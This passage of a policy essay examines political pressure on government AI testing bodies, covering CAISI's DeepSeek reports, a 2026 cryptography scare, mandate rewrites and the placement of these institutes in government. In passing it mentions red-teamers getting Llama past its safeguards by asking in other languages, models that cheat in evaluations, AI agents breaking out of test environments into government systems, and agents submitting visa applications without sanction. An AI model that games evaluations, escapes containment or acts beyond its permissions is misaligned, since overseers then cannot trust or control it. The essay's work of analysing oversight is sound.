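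The summary in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* went further, placing DeepSeek behind in performance, cost, security and adoption. Some of these comparisons flattered the American models. The cost evidence BABL AI cites is that one American model was 35 percent cheaper than DeepSeek's best model at similar performance, which doesn't show how the other three American models compared. DeepSeek's R1 was seven months older than GPT-5, but its V3.1 came out in the same month as GPT-5, so age can't explain the whole gap. Adoption doesn't measure quality or danger, and DeepSeek's had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. The test for political narratives counted only Chinese ones, so a model that repeated the US government's official line would have passed.

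CAISI's later findings have followed the same general pattern. It judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind the leading American models (NIST). In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026).

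Programmers argued about that last result on the forum Hacker News, where the evaluation was called a "hit piece" in one popular thread. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), published on a small technology site, describes the dispute. Critics objected to CAISI's use of held-out benchmarks, which evaluators keep unpublished, and some users posted their own tests in which V4 Pro performed "at frontier level" on advanced academic problems. CAISI has a good reason to hold benchmarks back, since a developer can train a model on published questions and raise its score without making it more capable, but outsiders then can't check the result. The users' tests don't contradict all of CAISI's findings, because a model can match the frontier on academic problems and trail it in cyberattacks. On a set of 285 hacking puzzles, CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score at 32 percent, against 46 percent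 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

There are two reasons to trust the measurements themselves. First, CAISI has published results that favor Chinese developers. In its tests, V4 Pro's cost ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive, which Doolpa scored as a win for DeepSeek, and CAISI's GLM-5.2 report included some good news about safeguards. Second, outsiders can check the jailbreaking results on the open-weight models.

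A second government has reached a similar conclusion about a more recent model. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hacking skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found them significantly below those of the most recent frontier models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This is weaker support than two separate tests would be, because the institutes worked together and Britain is a close American ally. Still, AISI has no duty to promote American AI and would have risked its reputation by signing a slanted report.

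It is also unclear which threat CAISI would be inflating. Calling Chinese models insecure makes them seem more dangerous to use, but calling them eight months behind makes China seem less dangerous as a competitor. The second finding is inconvenient for anyone who argues that the United States must avoid any delay. So far, the evidence supports complaints about NIST's headlines and choice of comparisons much better than complaints about CAISI's data.

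### The cryptography statement of December 2026

CNA (2026) reported that on December 3, 2026, the White House and the AI companies repeated the government's judgment that recent cryptography discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat." They could have been understating the risk, since both had reasons to calm the public, but the judgment could also be true.

Judging it requires separating two discoveries that are easy to confuse. Anthropic published the first on November 30. Its researchers had used unreleased Claude models to find a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These are two of the standards meant to replace RSA and other current methods that future quantum computers could break. Both standards rely on lattices, repeating grids of points in hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

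The new method is asymptotically faster than earlier ones, meaning that it is faster once the problem is large enough. Such a method can still be useless in practice. For example, a method that takes 1,000 × *n* steps is asymptotically faster than one that takes *n*² steps, but slower for every *n* below 1,000. Anthropic said that its method was still dramatically slower than existing attacks at the key sizes people use, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The method would take more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe (Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*).

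Outside cryptographers agreed. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, formed by some 21 of them, reviewed the work with Anthropic's cooperation and concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the new standards. The group advised everyone to continue adopting the standards. One member, Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT, said that nothing had changed for real-world security. Anthropic, however, said that the result slightly lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattices the two standards use.

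On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in encryption now in use. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published but declined to say which companies had made it, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. This second discovery remains secret, and the review group's reassurance about Anthropic's papers does not apply to it.

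The NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency assessed the disclosures with the companies involved. Their joint statement, also published on December 2, gave their conclusion but not the affected systems or technical details, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Independent cryptographers can't confirm or refute an assessment of a weakness they haven't seen. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, was one of the few people outside government to comment after a briefing. "Yes, it's a big deal," he wrote, adding that he couldn't yet give all the details (Scripps News' *AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data*).

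The NSA, in its own warning, called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat." It told operators of national security systems to upgrade at once and to isolate any system they couldn't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. This warning and the joint statement can both be true, though they sound inconsistent. Spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they have the means. If that takes five years, a shopper's card number will probably have expired, but the name of a secret agent may still be worth knowing. So the agent's employer has to act now, even though most people face no immediate danger.

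The NSA's warning is also the best evidence that the government was not deliberately understating the danger. A government that wanted to hide it would hardly have let its leading codebreaking agency demand urgent upgrades the same day. Secrecy also has an innocent explanation, since publishing a weakness before people have upgraded would help attackers. But the White House repeated only the reassuring half, which remains a concern because someone who read its December 3 statement but not the NSA's warning could easily conclude that the problem had been resolved.

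An earlier episode at NIST looks more like understating risk by omission. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Virginia and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For example, they could get Meta's Llama model to share information about joining terrorist groups by asking in languages such as Russian and Gujarati. NIST never published the resulting report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If these sources are right, the officials were guessing at what their next superiors would want, which is indirect politicization. The sources are anonymous, and NIST declined to comment. But it is harder to see a security reason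 for withholding this report, because NIST could have described the weaknesses without printing the prompts.

### Hype and dismissal

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) notes that many people believe AI companies routinely exaggerate what their products can do. The cryptography scare gave these people a good example to cite. Mert Mumtaz, who runs the cryptocurrency infrastructure company Helius, called it a "nothingburger" that had frightened people for no reason. He first said so before Anthropic released its papers, so he can't have been judging the research.

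Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, made a better argument. According to The Block, he considered the research very significant but asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left outsiders like him to reassure people. Ciaran Martin, formerly of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the situation "a clown show" and blamed the companies' silence.

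Anthropic did not make the exaggerated claim. Tom's Hardware traces the panic to a blog comment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a post by an app developer, and a reply from Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company and wrote that he had heard the same rumor. When Anthropic finally spoke, it played the finding down. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that Anthropic had spent part of November showing its results privately to cryptographers. Some silence during such a review is normal, but Anthropic could probably have ended the scare sooner by announcing that RSA was not affected.

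The complaint that warnings serve established companies is also partly reasonable. A large developer that asks for regulation may want to keep smaller ones out, and one way to check is to see whether its proposed rules would mainly burden itself. OpenAI's proposal to report its own models' misbehavior to the federal government seems to pass that check. Some people who worry about AI also have no product to sell. Staff at AISI, many of whom took a pay cut to work there, privately express concern about the safety of new systems, according to the Mint column, although their institute's budget depends on other people sharing that concern. When people have a stake in the answer, there is good reason to check their evidence, but it may still be right.

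Politicians who dismiss the risks often have a growth policy to protect. Growth is a legitimate aim, and a leader can pursue it without changing the risk estimate. In the worked example, a leader who puts the loss from delay at 2 units instead of 1 should act only if the risk is above 10 percent. She can accept an honest estimate of 8 percent, decline to act, and tell voters why. When Trump uses the word "hoax", by contrast, he denies that there is any danger to weigh against the loss from delay.

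### Telling bias from honest disagreement

Because nearly everyone in these disputes has a motive, motives alone can't show who is biased. The pattern of errors is more informative. Honest forecasters should miss in both directions, so a long run of misses in one direction suggests bias. Economists already use a statistical test of this kind on budget forecasts. But a sudden jump in AI progress can make everyone's estimates too low at once, so it helps to compare a government's forecasts with those of people who don't answer to it. If both groups err equally in the same direction, politics is an unlikely cause.

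Drafts can reveal bias even when there is only one report and so no pattern of errors to examine. For the DeepSeek evaluation, an investigator would ask whether CAISI's evaluators or someone above them chose the headline about "shortcomings and risks." For the cryptography statement, she would look for an earlier draft in which the agencies denied only an "immediate" threat, and ask who added "and widespread" and whether new evidence prompted the change.

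Independent tests provide the third kind of evidence. If other laboratories ran CAISI's jailbreaking tests on DeepSeek's models and found compliance far below 94 percent, CAISI would have to explain the difference. It might have a good explanation, since small changes in a prompt can alter a model's answers, but an institute would be hard to defend if its results repeatedly differed from everyone else's in the direction its government preferred. For the secret weaknesses in encryption, no one can make such a comparison until the details are published. Cryptographers could then work out how serious the threat was on December 2, 2026, and compare their answer with the agencies' analysis from that day, if the agencies have kept it unchanged.

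## The mandate: what the body is told to assess

The checks for bias described above can only be applied to a written report, and evaluators may never write one about a danger their government has told them not to assess. A body's mandate, the official statement of its purpose, can exclude a finding before anyone runs a test. It may omit some risks, or require stronger evidence of a risk than anyone can yet provide. It may also give the body a second duty, such as promoting the industry, that makes some findings unwelcome. Britain and the United States have both rewritten their institutes' mandates since early 2025.

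### From safety to security in Britain

On February 14, 2025, UK Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

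Kyle's reasons were national security, protection from crime, and economic growth. The government expected the institute to raise public confidence in AI and so speed its adoption. Good testing may well do that, but an institute that ministers value for building confidence will find it awkward to publish an alarming result.

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change," and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Even so, the mandate officially no longer included bias. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other programs in his department were dealing with bias, including one that helps develop remedies for discrimination by AI systems. Moving a risk to another office is better than dropping it, but developing remedies is a different job from testing the most capable models for bias.

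The word "security" suggests an attacker, but the government had understood AI safety to cover accidental as well as deliberate harm, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Rough, 2026). Kyle kept accidental harm at least partly in scope, warning in his letter that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

AISI has continued to work on that danger. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AISI believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). He also asked AISI to publish its briefing letter to him, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The new name didn't prevent the warning. But Burnham had reason to welcome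 it, because he has made control of AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20.

The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, had a different concern about the change. It saw AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning toward military and security uses of AI. A ministry that plans to use a model has reason to want it to pass its assessment.

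### Two new names in the United States

The US institute began with a broad mandate. In November 2023 the Commerce Department asked it to support standards for safety, security and testing, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and help researchers evaluate emerging risks and address "known impacts," as quoted in Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). When it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, it measured their biological and cyber capabilities and their ability to develop software and AI.

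On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. The word "safety" seems to have been dropped late in the planning, because five days earlier Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a name that still included it. Lutnick explained the change in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* by saying that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security." He said such standards would no longer limit innovators, but their systems would remain secure to national security standards. Carvao (2025) found this language somewhat contradictory in a comment on Harvard's website.

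The new list of duties kept cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It added the adoption of foreign AI systems, the state of international competition, and possible backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. It dropped authentication of AI-generated content and "known impacts", and it does not mention a model's ability to develop AI. That last omission matters because Burnham's warning is about systems that build better systems without human involvement.

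MacKenzie viewed the change more favorably in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, describing it as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That was true of much of the testing. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Lutnick had said a week earlier that people wanted somewhere to ask, "Is this a safe model?" He added that the government would not regulate the models.

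But the duties treat American and foreign systems differently. CAISI is to assess the capabilities of both, and Lutnick's statement mentions vulnerabilities in both, but the instruction to look for backdoors and foreign influence applies only to adversaries' systems. This helps explain CAISI's one-sided test of DeepSeek's models for political narratives. An evaluator could follow that instruction honestly and still produce a one-sided set of reports.

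In May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of a related body, the AI Safety Consortium, which became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said the change reflected expanded goals, including AI innovation and adoption, and would help carry out the president's AI action plan (The National (2026)).

CAISI's second renaming followed Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" wherever the law permits. According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the stated reason is that official language should reflect the technology's capabilities and the "limitless opportunities" it creates. The newspaper also reports that the change was meant to improve the public's increasingly negative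 view of AI.

CAISI's duties barely changed. The list NIST now publishes is nearly identical to the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI." For now, the order gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one.

The order's vocabulary can still make findings harder to report clearly. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, but the order's term "super intelligence" also covers a simple spam filter. An evaluator can therefore no longer rely on the word alone to report that a model is approaching superintelligence in the older sense, and must publish a finding that a model is nowhere near it under a heading that seems to contradict the finding.

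The definition may also change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence that reflects the capabilities praised in the order. Only Congress can change the legal definition, and the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). A definition limited to the most capable systems could exclude weaker but still dangerous systems from any law that used it.

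### Demonstrable risks

CAISI's instructions are to focus its evaluations of national security threats on "demonstrable risks." This focus is sensible because it discourages evaluators from spending public money on scenarios that no experiment could support or refute, and gives them an answer to a minister who accuses them of speculation.

"Demonstrable" could mean either that evaluators must be able to test for a risk or that somebody must already have shown the danger. The first meaning covers most of the dangers that worry evaluators. They could, for instance, give a model a chance to copy itself to another computer and see whether it does. Under the second, they can't report a risk until it is close to causing harm. A superior who dislikes a finding can choose the stricter meaning after seeing the result.

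Forecasts suffer most under the stricter meaning. Suppose an evaluator estimates from indirect evidence an 8 percent chance of a serious attack next year. She can't demonstrate that figure, so she leaves it out, and her readers treat the chance as zero. Leaving it out misleads them at least as badly as falsely reporting a lower figure would.

So far, CAISI seems to have interpreted the phrase fairly broadly. The words "such as" before the three named risks leave the list open, and CAISI has published research on models that cheat in evaluations. Its guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, published by NIST, also addresses incidents that occur before a model is released. But this breadth depends on how CAISI's leaders read "such as", and a new leader could read it differently without a new mandate.

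Under a better rule, evaluators would state how strong the evidence is for each risk instead of excluding any risk whose evidence falls below a fixed standard. They could report demonstrated risks separately from plausible but unproven ones, with a probability range for each.

### Who decides how much risk to accept

The US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) set out the classic distinction between risk assessment and risk management. It dealt mainly with chemicals that might cause cancer, and divided assessment into four steps: finding out whether a substance can cause the harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and how large the resulting risk is. In risk management, regulators then weigh that risk against costs and other public concerns to decide what to do.

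The committee wanted agencies to keep the two jobs distinct, but it did not recommend putting them in separate organizations, partly because assessors and regulators need to talk to each other. It also recognized that assessment involves choices that science can't settle. If rats develop tumors at high doses, for example, somebody has to choose a method for estimating the risk to people at low doses. The committee recommended that agencies write guidelines for such choices in advance.

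AI evaluators make similar choices. A model that fails a hacking task in an hour might succeed in a week with an expert's help, so evaluators must decide how much time and help to give it before they report that it can't do the task. If they set these limits before testing, a minister who dislikes the result can't easily change it by asking for different limits.

In November 2026 a committee of British MPs proposed a firmer separation of roles. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. According to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology law, the committee wants AISI to supply the technical evidence and ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept. A new regulator would enforce the limits, with legal powers to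 require independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a model's release.

Under this plan, AISI could report that a model raises the risk of a cyberattack without having to defend a decision to block it. Voters could tell whether a bad outcome came from poor evidence, a minister's tolerance for risk or weak enforcement. The committee identified ten weaknesses, one of which is that Britain has not defined unacceptable harms or risk thresholds. Without a threshold, readers will tend to treat an evaluator's choice of words as the decision, so if she calls a risk "serious," she will seem to be recommending action.

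The separation alone would not make AISI independent, since a minister could still tell it which questions to study. The separation would also be incomplete, because ministers can't choose a sensible threshold without asking the evaluators what they can measure. The committee also hopes that British expertise in testing will support an export industry. That is a reasonable ambition, but the government should have a body other than AISI sell British testing services, because AISI's findings might affect the sales.

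### BSE and the double mandate

In late 1986, British government veterinary scientists identified a new fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food had to support the farming industry and also protect the public, since it was responsible for much of the policy on food safety.

In 1989 a group of scientists led by the zoologist Richard Southwood advised the government that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health. They warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Officials often repeated the reassurance without the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras to show that beef was safe.

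In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. The new form has since killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

The public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied and had sincerely believed the risk to be remote. It also found that the ministry had no policy of favoring producers over consumers. The government had taken precautions, such as banning from human food the cattle tissues most likely to be infectious.

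The inquiry criticized officials for being so anxious to prevent an overreaction that they did not tell people about the possible risk. This weakened the precautions, because slaughterhouse workers and inspectors who believed that BSE could not harm people had less reason to remove every piece of banned tissue. A double mandate may have contributed to that anxiety, since a ministry responsible for the beef trade will be especially aware of what a food scare would cost. The double mandate also made the officials' reassurance hard to trust afterward, even for people who accepted that it had been sincere.

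Parliament passed the Food Standards Act 1999 before the inquiry had finished. The act created the Food Standards Agency, which began work in April 2000. The agency's main purpose is to protect public health and the interests of consumers in relation to food, and it has no duty to promote farming. The act also lets it publish its advice to ministers, subject to limits such as those on confidential information, so a minister who rejects the advice can't easily hide it.

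The agency also enforces some food rules, so Parliament did not fully separate assessment from management. It did separate consumer protection from industry promotion, which is a different division from the one the Commons committee proposes for AI. CAISI's mandate mainly lacks separation from industry promotion, since its duties include opposing foreign regulation of the companies whose models it tests.

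Congress made a similar change in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency.

### A law or a minister's instruction

AISI and CAISI got their present mandates without a legislative vote. Lutnick announced CAISI's mandate in a press statement, and Kyle wrote in his letter that he had "instructed" AISI to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country.

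This method let Kyle set up a team on criminal misuse as soon as he saw a need for it, whereas amending a law might have taken a year. He also explained his instructions to a parliamentary committee in a public letter, so anyone can compare AISI's later work with them. A minister who changed a mandate privately would leave no such record. AISI, which is now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI (AI Security Institute). That mission is broad, but the next minister can narrow it as quickly as Kyle did.

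A mandate set in law is harder to change, and the government has to argue for any change in public. Evaluators can cite the law when a superior says that a subject is outside their remit. But a law can preserve a bad mandate or become outdated as new risks appear. The safest arrangement is probably a law that sets a broad purpose and protects the findings, but lets ministers choose priorities through published instructions.

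Members of Congress have tried for several years to give the US institute a legal basis. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and others sought to establish it through a spending bill in 2024, and he promised in February 2025 to try again, according to Brookings. By July 2026 there were two main proposals, which Transformer described:

- The AI Security and Innovation Act would put CAISI's role into law, modestly increase its funding, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The House Science Committee considered it in late June.
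- The Great American AI Act, drafted by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would move CAISI elsewhere in the Commerce Department and have it license the organizations that audit AI companies. The two had not introduced it by July. Most Democrats objected to the reach of a provision overriding state laws, and its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

Neither proposal had become law by July. Any bill that has not passed both chambers will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so as of December 2026 supporters have only weeks left before they must reintroduce them.

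Passing a law would protect CAISI from being abolished by a press release. But if Congress simply copied CAISI's present duties into the law, it would also make permanent the focus on "demonstrable risks" and the duty to resist foreign regulation. Under the licensing proposal, CAISI might hesitate to publish test results showing that an auditor it had approved had missed a serious danger, because it would have its own licensing decision to defend.

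### Would testing damage NIST?

Some people doubt that NIST should do this work at all. McBride (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity*, argued that NIST owes its influence to more than a century of politically neutral measurement, and that judging particular AI systems would give companies and politicians a reason to influence the results, which could damage its reputation as a whole. McBride cited a report that NIST staff had threatened to resign in March 2024 over the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, because they thought his links to the effective altruism movement could compromise the institute's objectivity.

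Brookings replies that NIST already tests products. Since 2017 it has measured the accuracy of facial recognition programs that developers submit voluntarily, and it ranks them by how well they identify people of different ages, sexes and racial backgrounds. NIST publishes the results even though they can embarrass a company.

The comparison is limited because NIST can check whether a facial recognition program correctly matches two photographs of the same person, but nobody can similarly check an estimate of the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. Events since 2024 have also supported McBride's prediction of political pressure. For example, the White House removed CAISI's director and ordered the center to stop publishing assessments.

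But testing would still be subject to politics if NIST didn't do it. Governments would still want to know what the models can do, and they would ask another department, perhaps one that is more secretive and has less experience of careful measurement. McBride himself accepted that NIST was probably a good home for the institute. His argument supports protecting the testers and keeping their work distinct from the rest of NIST better than it supports not testing.

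## Where national AI institutes sit in government

Senior officials will probably hear the findings of a testing body that works close to them, but they can also easily press it to change those findings. A more distant body has more freedom but is easier to ignore. In a 1949 book, Sherman Kent argued for keeping intelligence analysts at a distance. The political scientist Willmoore Kendall replied in a review that year that intelligence existed to help elected leaders influence events, so analysts had to work closely with them.

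An institute can also lack both influence and independence. In June 2026, CAISI was too far removed from the White House to have much say in a decision about a model it had just tested, but administration officials could still tell it to stop publishing.

### CAISI in the Commerce Department

CAISI is part of NIST, whose director reports to the commerce secretary. A finding that CAISI's head wants the president to know about would therefore normally pass through the NIST director and then the commerce secretary, who is responsible for promoting American business.

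In June, the US government decided to put Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable under export controls, which restrict what a company may supply to foreign customers. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department made the decision only in a technical sense. The people with real influence included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks. Even Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seems to have had less influence than they did, so a testing unit two levels below him had little chance of affecting the decision.

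Chris Fall, then head of CAISI, was not among the seven officials Politico named as taking part in the White House's first discussions of Mythos. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access to the models, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for terms friendlier to industry.

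Transformer may favor a stronger CAISI, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for a lot of work on AI safety. CAISI's results may also have informed the discussions without anyone mentioning it to reporters. But if the officials had considered the results decisive, they would probably have wanted Fall there to explain them.

Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). They worry that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. But the other departments have conflicts of their own. The Department of Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the military wants to use the models that CAISI would be testing. Moving CAISI would change which policies its findings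 might reflect badly on, but a cabinet secretary could still overrule it. The publication Transformer doesn't expect a move soon.

### An informal line to the White House

The Associated Press wrote in November about the request that CAISI's staff report informally to a White House office, but it did not name the office or say what the staff were supposed to report.

The export-control episode supports the more hopeful view that this change will give CAISI more prominence. If CAISI staff had been briefing the White House in June, the people deciding what to do about Mythos might at least have had to respond to their evidence. But CAISI could also lose freedom, because officials with a policy to defend will see its findings early and can ask for changes. More broadly, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a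 national security matter that requires secrecy and executive discretion, and giving less weight to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

Both readings may be correct, since the White House could listen to CAISI more and also interfere with it more. The arrangement's informality is at least as worrying as its closeness. A formal reporting line would specify who receives a finding and when. It would also give Congress someone to question, whereas presidents of both parties have resisted letting their closest advisers testify.

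Public access to documents could suffer too. The analysts' memo on Venezuela became public through an open records request in 2025. The Freedom of Information Act covers the Commerce Department, but not White House offices whose only job is to advise the president. CAISI's own copies of a report would still fall under the act, although the government can withhold some documents. If an evaluator gives her findings only in conversation, there may be no document to request.

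CAISI could reduce these risks by finishing each report and saving a dated copy before it briefs the White House. Officials could still disagree with a finding, but anyone investigating later could tell whether the text had changed after the briefing.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, in a social media post reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force, which reports to the president and Wiles.

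The White House released few details at first, but Politico obtained the force's charter. Three people familiar with the discussions confirmed that the document was genuine, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian news report. The charter names three vice chairs:

- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office
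- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law

Other members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Bessent, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The National Security Agency also has a representative. Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice advise the group from outside. The published accounts, which may be incomplete, do not mention CAISI.

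The Super Intelligence Force's main job is to recommend policy. It must report to Trump on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what role the government should play. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report must cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches. But officials told the Wall Street Journal that the force would leave most risk management to the industry, and the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

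The force has 120 days to report. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from October 15, when the members adopted the charter, so the report would be due on February 12, 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement, it would be due on February 1. Wiles can extend the force or transfer its functions to an agency, so she could eventually make CAISI much more important or give its work to someone else.

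The force has commissioned its study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and Sacks will lead it, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. It has not asked CAISI to write the study, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability." Sacks co-chairs the council, and he warned earlier in the year that overzealous testing could slow the release of models. The council's members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, another chipmaker, according to NTD's *Trump Appoints Major Tech Leaders to White House Council*.

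These people know a lot about AI, and the council also includes John Martinis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist. But Huang's and Su's companies could lose sales if the government slowed AI development, so readers will have good reason to check the council's conclusions against independent evidence. CAISI could supply some of that evidence, and whether the council requests and publishes it will be an early test of whether reporting to the White House has made CAISI more prominent.

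The task force already does more than advise. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations and prevent it from happening again, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). On December 3, the task force's leaders and AI companies set deadlines for four goals of the voluntary White House accord. Under one of them, the companies must hire outside safety auditors by the end of December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

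Those auditors could give the government more information about the companies, or an excuse to do less testing itself. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor has said the government won't just wait for companies to report that they have done their work. He suggested officials should be able to verify the auditors' findings. CAISI is an obvious candidate to do the verifying, but Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn told the AP it is unclear what role government testing would play alongside the companies' own evaluators.

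Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who helped draft one of the bills on CAISI, objected that the task force lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress. A task force can settle disputes between departments faster than a new law can, which would have been useful in June. But the president can dissolve it as easily as he created it, and evaluators who rely on its support could suddenly lose it.

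### One official for intelligence and AI policy

Clayton now oversees the intelligence agencies' analysis of AI and coordinates the policy that the analysis is supposed to inform. The force had also put him and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, in charge of a working group on the White House accord. Clayton is now acting national cyber director too, so he holds both of the offices that were meant to lead the group.

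One argument for combining these jobs is that the agencies know things about foreign AI programs and hackers that CAISI does not, and Clayton can bring that knowledge directly into decisions. He also has the seniority to make departments cooperate. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the agencies had wanted a larger role in evaluating advanced models. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already described a struggle in May between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over who should supervise those models. Trump's choice of chairman gave the intelligence agencies an advantage.

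Clayton has publicly taken a position on a question that his analysts have to assess. "The risk of not being first is high," he said when Trump announced the force. An analyst who concluded that China is far behind, or that racing ahead is more dangerous than a delay, would be contradicting the head of the intelligence agencies on his own policy. If Rovner is right that leaders press analysts hardest after committing themselves in public, Clayton will be most tempted to pressure his analysts if opposition to the administration's AI policy grows.

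The legal safeguards also depend on the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs the force and chooses the ombudsman. An analyst who believed that someone had distorted an AI assessment to fit the force's policy would therefore have to complain to an ombudsman chosen by the force's own chairman.

William Casey, CIA director under President Reagan, held a similar combination of roles. He sat in the cabinet and promoted the administration's policy in Central America while his agency assessed events there. In 1987 the congressional committees investigating the Iran-Contra affair found evidence that he had misrepresented intelligence or used it selectively to support that policy.

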